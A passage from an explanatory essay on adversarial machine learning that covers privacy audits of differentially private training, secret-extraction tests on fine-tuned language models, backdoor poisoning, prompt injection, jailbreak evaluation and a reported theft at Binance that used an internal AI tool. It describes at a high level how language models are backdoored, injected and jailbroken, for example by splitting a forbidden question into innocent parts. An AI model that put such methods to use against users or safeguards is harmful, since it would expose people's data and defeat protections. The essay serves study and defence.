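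Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a published method with an apparent $\varepsilon$ of 0.21 on handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models on the ordinary data and another 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled digit. Their attack detected the extra digit in 4,922 of the models that had trained on it and raised 174 false alarms, a ratio of 28. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.2. After allowing for chance, they concluded that the true $\varepsilon$ was above 2.79. The program had divided by the number of records in a group one time too many, so it added far too little noise. The method's inventors accepted the finding and began fixing the error.

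An audit can refute a guarantee but can't confirm one, because a better attack might succeed. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) warns that auditors often try several cut-offs for their attack and report the best result, which can make an audit appear to refute a sound guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by choosing the cut-off on a separate set of models, which they then discarded.

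Training thousands of copies of a large language model for an audit is impractical. Newer methods need only a single training run, and *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes one that detects violations earlier audits miss. The errors used to test it include doubling the number of training steps without increasing the noise to match.

Another approach is to inspect the program as it runs. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran software on pairs of datasets that differed in one record, using the same random numbers for both, and checked whether anything changed that shouldn't have. They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. One program removed extreme values from the data but then used the original data in its calculation, so a single outlier could have an unlimited effect. They found no violations in JAX Privacy, the library Google used for VaultGemma.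 *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has also used it to fine-tune models with several billion parameters.

### Secrets repeated up to 50 times

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested whether noisy training stops a model from revealing private details. They added 800 secrets (email addresses and phone numbers) to the fine-tuning data of four small language models, repeating each secret between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted each model with the text that preceded a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in the output. This was an audit only in a loose sense, because they calculated no lower bound for $\varepsilon$. The first three columns of figures show the share of secrets recovered among those repeated 50 times. The last shows accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing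 would score about 33%.

| Model | Ordinary training | Capped gradients, no noise | With noise, $\varepsilon = 5$ | Accuracy, ordinary → with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 78.8% → 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 86.5% → 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 74.6% → 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 45.8% | 45.0% | 0% | 54.1% → 32.4% |

The researchers recovered none of the secrets in 9,600 tests with noise, across all levels of repetition and three training runs per model. Ten random attempts per secret also failed. Capping the gradients without noise delayed the leaks in some models but didn't reliably prevent them.

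VaultGemma leaked nearly half of the most repeated secrets after ordinary fine-tuning. Its differential privacy guarantee covers only the text that Google trained it on, so a company that fine-tunes it on customer records without adding noise gets no protection for those records.

The loss of accuracy is severe and leaves VaultGemma no better than guessing. Some of the loss comes from using the same settings with and without noise. When Noor and colleagues chose the settings separately for each model, Gemma 3's accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 72.4%, though Llama did no better than before. The attacks were fairly simple, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger prompts or more attempts might recover something.

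### What a large epsilon is worth

With an $\varepsilon$ of 8, an attacker can go from 50% confidence to near certainty that a record was in the training data, and some Gboard models have a higher $\varepsilon$. Modi and colleagues call the usefulness of such guarantees in the worst case dubious.

The usual reply is that real attackers do much worse than the worst case. Noor and colleagues got almost the same results at $\varepsilon$ values of 3, 5 and 8, although the permitted change in the odds is about 150 times as large at 8 as at 3. But for some records, the risk may be close to the proved limit. Modi and colleagues report that audits of DP-SGD have come within 30% of the proved $\varepsilon$ under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker, including some in which the attacker sees only the final model. Those audits used records chosen to be easy to detect, so a typical person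 is probably safer, but someone with a very unusual record may not be.

Modi and colleagues also propose filtering out suspicious records during training, which keeps the proof intact and reduces the $\varepsilon$ that audits can detect to almost zero. They accept that the true privacy could be better than the proof guarantees, or the audits could be missing some leakage. The proved $\varepsilon$ is safer to rely on, because many defences have looked strong only until someone designed an attack for them.

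A large $\varepsilon$ is more useful against extraction than against membership inference. Suppose a record contains a random ten-digit phone number. A model trained without that record has a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing the number in a single guess. At $\varepsilon = 8$, training on the record can raise the chance to at most about 1 in 3.4 million, plus $\delta$. With the $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ that Noor and colleagues used, the maximum is about 1 in 100,000. An attacker could therefore learn that someone's record was used and still be very unlikely to extract the number in it.

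### Information that appears in many records

If $k$ records contain the same secret, the limit for all of them together is $k\varepsilon$ (if $\delta$ is zero). Some documents could appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Seven copies of a sequence would have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 1.2 million. A person whose address is on hundreds of web pages gets no meaningful guarantee.

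Developers can deal with this by protecting a larger unit, as Gboard does when it treats all of a user's contributions as one record. Sinha and McKenna agree that this is better when it is clear whose data is whose. A hospital could likewise treat all of a patient's notes as one record. For web text, nobody has a reliable list of which pages concern which person, and removing duplicates is only a partial substitute.

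The noise may protect repeated secrets better than the formula guarantees. For secrets repeated 50 times, Noor and colleagues' combined $\varepsilon$ was 250, which is too high to guarantee any protection, yet they recovered none of the secrets. The same effect also stops models from learning facts that developers want them to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. At an $\varepsilon$ of 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those repeated 900 times.

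### The cost to rare groups

The noise that hides a single record also hides what a few records have in common. If only five patients in the training data have a certain disease, strictly limiting the influence of their records also limits what the model can learn about the disease. Capping gradients can make this worse, because unusual records tend to produce large ones. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that some groups lose more accuracy than others. Patients with rare conditions may also be the most exposed to membership inference, so the people who most need the protection could lose the most accuracy.

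A model that hasn't learned a fact may also make one up. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each statement against the real articles. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's statements were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2, which came out before any of those articles existed, scored 39.1%. A medical model with this weakness could give confident but wrong answers about the conditions it had seen least.

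One remedy is to train a model on public text without noise and add noise only when fine-tuning it on private records. Ramesh and colleagues found that fine-tuning with noise had no significant effect on facts the model had already learned. The VaultGemma team objects that this leaves the public text unprotected, even though it can contain personal details. This approach is still a reasonable choice for a hospital whose records were never online. It doesn't help when the model can learn about a disease only from five of the hospital's patients. In that case, the hospital has to choose between privacy and accuracy or find more records.

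### Attacks outside the guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, so it offers no protection against attacks that don't depend on that effect. Evasion happens after training. A prompt injection like EchoLeak can steal documents that were never in the training data. Model stealing copies what the model learned from all the records together. Differential privacy still protects the people in the training data when this happens, because no calculation on a private model's answers can weaken the guarantee, but it doesn't prevent the copying.

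Differential privacy partly protects against poisoning, because it limits the effect of any single poisoned record. But 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. At $\varepsilon = 2$ per document, the combined $\varepsilon$ for all 250 would be 500, which is too large to give much protection.

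## What the cases share, and whether adversarial machine learning is the right place to start

The attacks on spam filters, image classifiers and language models differ in what the attacker needs access to and in how often anyone has observed them outside a laboratory.

| Attack | Stage | Access needed | What the attacker gains | Seen outside research? | Best defence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
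| Disguising spam | Use | Sending messages | Delivery | Yes, for over 20 years | Frequent retraining |
| Poisoning a filter or classifier | Training | Some of the training data | Wrong answers or a useless filter | Practitioners have reported cases | Testing new data before learning from it |
| Altering images | Use | The file or the object, and the model or a substitute | A wrong label | Crude changes, yes; invisible ones, no prominent case | Adversarial training; certificates for very small changes |
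| Planting a backdoor in a language model | Training | Publishing text that developers collect | Behaviour that a trigger sets off | Propaganda, yes; a backdoor, no known case | Filtering data; checking commands before they run |
| Prompt injection | Use | Text that the model will read | Harmful actions, leaked documents | Yes, mostly crude attempts | Software limits on what the model can do |
| Model stealing | Use | Queries | The model's parameters or skill | Alleged, on a very large scale | Detecting suspicious accounts; returning less information |
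| Membership inference and model inversion | Use | Queries, plus similar data | Facts about people | No prominent case | Differential privacy |
| Training-data extraction | Use | Queries | Passages from the training data | Yes, song lyrics in a German court case | Removing duplicates; differential privacy |
| Gradient inversion | Training | Participants' updates, or their sum | Participants' records | No known case | Secure aggregation over many participants, with added noise |

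The lack of a known case does not prove that nobody has tried an attack, since several of these could go unnoticed.

### Why defences keep failing

Most of these defences looked strong until someone who knew how they worked attacked them. This happened to all thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020 and to most of the twelve language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025.

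Papernot explains much of this by the order of moves. If the defender must commit to a design first, the attacker can study it before choosing an attack. Backdoors and watermarks are both hidden responses that someone plants in a model. Whoever plants the response moves first, so a defender can later change a backdoored model, and a thief can later change a stolen copy of a watermarked one. In 2018 Papernot expected the second mover to have the advantage in both cases, because removing a planted response was often easier than planting one that lasts.

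That expectation has held up better for watermarks than for backdoors. The watermarks that Liu and colleagues tested could not reliably identify copies, even before anyone tried to remove the watermarks. But Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived later training on clean data, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the model has a backdoor.

Differential privacy and certified image classifiers are exceptions to this pattern. Their proofs cover every attack within a stated limit, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing an attack after seeing the defense, provided the program does what the proof assumes. Such proofs are possible only when someone can state the goal mathematically.

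### Goals with and without a definition

According to *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the older problems were manageable because the attacker's goal and limits were well defined and success was easy to measure. With altered images, the attacker wants a wrong label and may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and the researcher measures accuracy on a test set. With jailbreaks, however, "harmful" has no formal definition, the attacker may write anything, and researchers usually ask another language model to judge the result. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers that the judge misses.

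It can even be unclear what counts as an attack. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing new. Cooper and colleagues' deliberately flawed extraction test had the same problem because the prompt contained the answer.

Machine unlearning, or making a trained model forget something, shows how a well-defined goal can become vague. The original aim was to make a model indistinguishable from one that had never trained on a particular record, and exact methods for this exist. Developers of language models now want to remove whole topics, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons, while keeping the model good at virology. No list of records corresponds to such a topic, so there is no obvious model to compare the result with.

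Prompt injection falls somewhere in between. Although the range of possible attacks is unlimited, Rando and colleagues accept that the attacker's goal is often clear, since a researcher can check whether an agent sent the forbidden email. It may therefore be possible to define safe actions even when nobody can define safe text, and designs such as CaMeL can enforce a strict rule on the agent's actions rather than on the text it reads.

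### The case for starting with attacks

An ordinary accuracy test doesn't measure how a model performs under attack. The undefended CIFAR-10 classifier scores high on unaltered images but fails on every attacked one. Accuracy on unaltered inputs is therefore not enough to evaluate a model whose inputs come from people with a reason to deceive it.

Judging a defence also requires a strong attack, even when the defence comes with a proof. In one case, an audit using membership inference found that a private training program was adding far too little noise. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards attacks too much, but accepts that work on certified defences depended on earlier attacks, which established what a guarantee had to cover. Research on attacks can also reduce alarm. Zhang cites a review of gradient inversion that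 found some threats were weaker than earlier papers had suggested.

The field has also given developers and lawmakers a shared vocabulary, which many developers had lacked. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups. Some mixed evasion and cryptographic keys in the same sentence. More than a third felt insecure about attacks on their models. Of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire, 13 listed performance among their company's goals for machine learning and only 6 listed security. The sample is small, but a team that can't distinguish a poisoned dataset from a stolen password will struggle to decide who should deal with either.

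European law now uses the categories of adversarial machine learning and several of the field's own names for them. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. A postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that developers would use to show compliance were late.

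NIST's taxonomy already supplies shared definitions, and the European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 that list data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks specific to AI. But Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how accurate a system must remain under attack or how large a change to an input it must withstand.

### Is research on language models making progress?

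Rando and colleagues, who include some of the researchers best known for attacking published defences, think the field may waste another decade. Even robustness to tiny pixel changes remains unsolved after more than ten years of work. Research has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. People still find better attacks on language models than algorithms do, so a defender can't search for the worst case automatically. Companies also change their models without notice, which prevents other researchers from repeating a test.

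Rando and colleagues answer four opposing views. The first is that progress is slow because the field has finally taken on the real problem. On this view, researchers always knew that tiny pixel changes were a stand-in for realistic attacks. They could invent similar exercises for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length opening, but they have chosen to face unrestricted attackers instead. Rando and colleagues reply that a field that can't solve a narrow, exact problem has little hope of solving a broad, vague one.

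Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model only has to avoid ever explaining how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to reject pictures it would mistake for cats and still recognise real ones. But a user can split the forbidden question into several innocent ones, so it is hard to define "never explaining" or test for it.

Companies increasingly rely on layers of filters and secrecy about the details to make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but they worry that outsiders can't properly test a complicated secret system. They also point out that other industries have suffered serious breaches after keeping researchers away from their products.

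Finally, newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues see real progress only against the average attack, not the worst one. The prompt-injection competition fits this view, since some models resisted far better than others but none resisted every attempt. How much the average matters depends on the harm. A bank is better off losing money to one fraudulent email in 200 than to one in 12, but a single successful attack may be enough if it produces a usable recipe for a weapon.

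Some of their criticisms have weakened. They call it infeasible to test membership inference by retraining a generative model without a given text. That objection still holds for leading models, but Hayes et al. and Banaei et al. have made comparisons of this kind with models of up to about 1 billion parameters.

Rando and colleagues still consider it worthwhile to demonstrate an attack on a real system when the potential harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. They ask researchers to say whether a paper is meant to expose such a weakness or to advance the science, because advancing the science calls for exactly defined problems. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a single published success rate as a measure of a chatbot's security.

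### Real attackers use simpler methods

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, raises a different objection. Criminals weigh costs against gains, and they have no reason to solve an optimisation problem if a simple trick works.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues examined deployed systems that had millions of users, and they had full access to the software. They concluded, as Gilmer and colleagues had, that the adversarial examples most common in research were not a significant concern for real systems, and that simpler attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. In one published example, researchers fooled a self-driving system by projecting images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around a road.

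Many of the weaknesses they found lay in ordinary code that combined the answers of several models. For instance, if the first model failed to stop an invalid input, the next one would process data it was not designed for. They also found that attackers who knew everything about a system seldom succeeded on the first try. This suggests that refusing to answer someone who has sent several wrong inputs in a row could be a simple defence that requires no change to the model. In video, the effect of a physical adversarial object flickered from frame to frame, which could serve as a warning sign.

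They did not publish enough about the products for anyone to check these observations, but the observations fit the history of spam and the mostly crude injections on the open web. However, a simple attack is still an attack on a learned model, and a spammer who writes "vi@gra" is practising evasion. The objection applies more to the field's preference for invisible changes than to its basic method of working out what an attacker could do and trying it.

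### What practitioners report

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI and compared the access outsiders have to their systems with the access that published attacks assume. Of the respondents, 32.8% let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs, while 25.1% gave outsiders no access to the data, the model or its outputs.

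All six kinds of attack in the survey were possible against some systems, in the sense that an attacker could get the necessary access. White-box evasion was possible in only 4.1% of cases, but black-box evasion was possible in 34.6%, the usual form of model stealing in 35.3% and membership inference in 37.3%. These figures don't measure whether the attacks would work, and they leave out employees and clients, who may have more access than the public.

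The survey also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that attacks need.

| Queries allowed or needed | Respondents' systems | Papers on black-box evasion | Papers on model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

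The other 19.1% of respondents gave no answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on a middle range of query limits that is rare in practice. This mismatch matters less than it seems, because an attack also works on systems that allow more queries than the attack needs. An attack that needs 1,000 queries could run against about 24% of the systems, and reducing the number to 100 would raise that share only to about 29%.

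A limit on each customer also doesn't constrain an attacker with many accounts. In the first distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported, accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each.

Later work, such as Souly and colleagues' 250-document backdoor, has largely answered the survey's criticism of poisoning research. Of the 16 earlier poisoning papers the survey drew on, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but only 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could reach their training data directly. Many companies are also exposed through models they did not train. Almost half of respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned somebody else's model, which could already contain a backdoor or a trap for private data.

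Grosse and colleagues collected their answers between April and July 2023 and did not recruit people who worked only with products like ChatGPT. Their survey therefore provides little evidence about agents that read email and browse the web, which are much more exposed to text from strangers. The researchers found no sign that practitioners who knew more about AI security gave outsiders less access.

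### The system around the model

Papernot argues that a model can be only as secure as the system that hosts it. A flaw in the chip that runs a model could expose the data the model processes, however well the developer trained the model. The system's security can also depend on the model. If a network relies on a learned model to detect intruders, someone who can fool the model may be able to bring down the whole network.

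The practitioners whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed described whole workflows, with data from several sources and more than one model, while most research papers study a single model in isolation. The wider view helps explain attacks like EchoLeak, which combined misleading input to the model with conventional security flaws.

Evtimov and colleagues draw on a principle from ordinary computer security. Perfect security is usually impossible, so the aim is to make an attack take more resources than it is worth. A developer who follows this principle may do better by restricting an agent's permissions than by spending the same effort to raise its resistance to injections from 98% to 99%. But the developer would have to attack the model to learn that it fails 2% of the time.

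### More attacks than defences

Zhang's complaint is about how researchers spend their time. In 16 academic overviews of AI security and privacy, Zhang counted 644 different papers on attacks and 518 on defences, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. That ratio averaged 2.15 in a further set of survey articles and ranged from about 2 to 3.5 at the four main security conferences. Leading machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, however, had slightly more papers on defences.

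Zhang's explanation is that the two kinds of paper face different standards. An attack has to work only once, perhaps on one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold up across models, datasets and attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much worse. Demonstrating a weakness in a university laboratory is also cheaper than building protection into a product and maintaining it.

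The count is less reliable than the explanation, because it depends heavily on which overviews Zhang included. Adding up the citations in each overview, without removing duplicates, gives a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out one overview of black-box attacks lowers this to 1.10, and leaving out one on certified defences raises it to 1.92. The count also misses defences that companies use but don't publish.

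Zhang takes seriously the view that the field must map threats before it can defend against them, but thinks this no longer applies to well-studied attacks such as adversarial examples and membership inference. Another view is that good defences exist but are too expensive or awkward to use. Zhang partly accepts this and broadens the request to include engineering, maintenance and realistic testing. The broader request seems better because so many published defences failed their first serious test that simply publishing more would achieve little. Testing CaMeL or differential privacy in ordinary products could show whether people can accept their drawbacks.

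### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's first report on how they did it. In June an engineer on the team that ran the company's wallets downloaded a tampered installer for an AI coding tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded another engineer to download a coding exercise that contained malware.

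On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. On one they found a credential that let them deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a program that reached the system for authorising transfers. Binance's summary, quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), lists the compromised AI tool as one technique among several.

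Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the tool the new element in the attack. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports his view that the other steps, from the fake recruiter to the overly broad permissions, did not require a language model. Other experts have played down AI's part, including Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security, who said in Yaffe-Bellany and Volz's *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era* that North Korea, which the FBI blames for the theft, had hackers capable of this before AI. But Saxe was speaking before Binance disclosed the hijacked tool, and was discussing whether the hackers needed AI of their own, so he and Segal could both be right.

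Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) points out that Binance has not explained which function of the tool the hackers abused, so it is unknown how far the theft involved adversarial machine learning. The hackers may have fed the tool planted instructions. They may equally have used it as the engineer could, since they controlled the engineer's computer. In that case, a model that resisted every prompt injection would have made no difference. Either way, the tool's threat model should have covered what an attacker could do with it after taking over an employee's computer. Limiting the tool's permissions would have helped in both cases, but no change to the model would have stopped the tampered installer or the fake interview.

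### Secrets that leaked before reaching a model

In November 2026, the security company Dragos published an experiment that gives clearer evidence of a leak outside the model. A team led by HD Moore sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The prompts contained invented passwords, access keys and web addresses that nobody else had reason to use. Each secret went to one provider in one request, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, so the team could tell where a leak had begun.

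Strangers used the secrets from at least three companies that host models. They took hundreds of access keys for Amazon's cloud service, tried some within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them. Some resellers, which send customers' prompts to the cheapest host, could read and keep the prompts with ordinary logging features. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory visited the secret web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. They did so for about two thirds of the prompts whose sender had asked for no data collection or no retention.

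The stolen keys almost certainly did not come from a model's memory, because a few hours left very little time to train a model on the prompts. Moore also noted that one provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before the model ran, so somebody must have copied them at the entrance to the provider's systems. Differential privacy limits leaks of training data through a model, so it couldn't have protected these prompts, but choosing a provider carefully and removing passwords before sending the prompts would have.

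The secrets were invented, and according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*, the study does not show that all providers leak conversations. The study's method closely resembles Noor and colleagues' test with planted secrets. Attacking or baiting one's own system can therefore be useful even when the model is not at fault.

### Which first line?

If "first line of defence" means that developers should attack their own model before anyone else does, the evidence supports this approach wherever strangers can influence the training data, supply inputs or see the model's answers. This includes spam and fraud filters, agents that read email or web pages, and models that a hospital or company trains on private records and intends to release. In each case, a model can get excellent results on an ordinary test while a simple attack on it succeeds.

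Even then, a threat model should come before the attack. Evtimov and colleagues start with one for any system, identifying who might abuse the system, what they can reach and what they would gain. For the quarter of surveyed systems that gave outsiders no access, a developer using a threat model might look first at employees' permissions or the source of a downloaded model. A threat model would have pointed to the credentials on engineers' computers at Binance, and to the companies that handled Dragos's prompts in transit.

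If starting with adversarial machine learning means relying on adversarial training to protect the model, the evidence supports it only for a narrow class of threats. Adversarial training helps most against small, well-defined changes to images and against disguised spam until spammers find new words. It does much less for language models, so an agent that can send money or delete files needs limits outside the model. It does not protect the privacy of training records, for which differential privacy is the stronger choice when the loss of accuracy is tolerable. A company has to guard against copying of its model mainly by controlling accounts and limiting how much each answer reveals.
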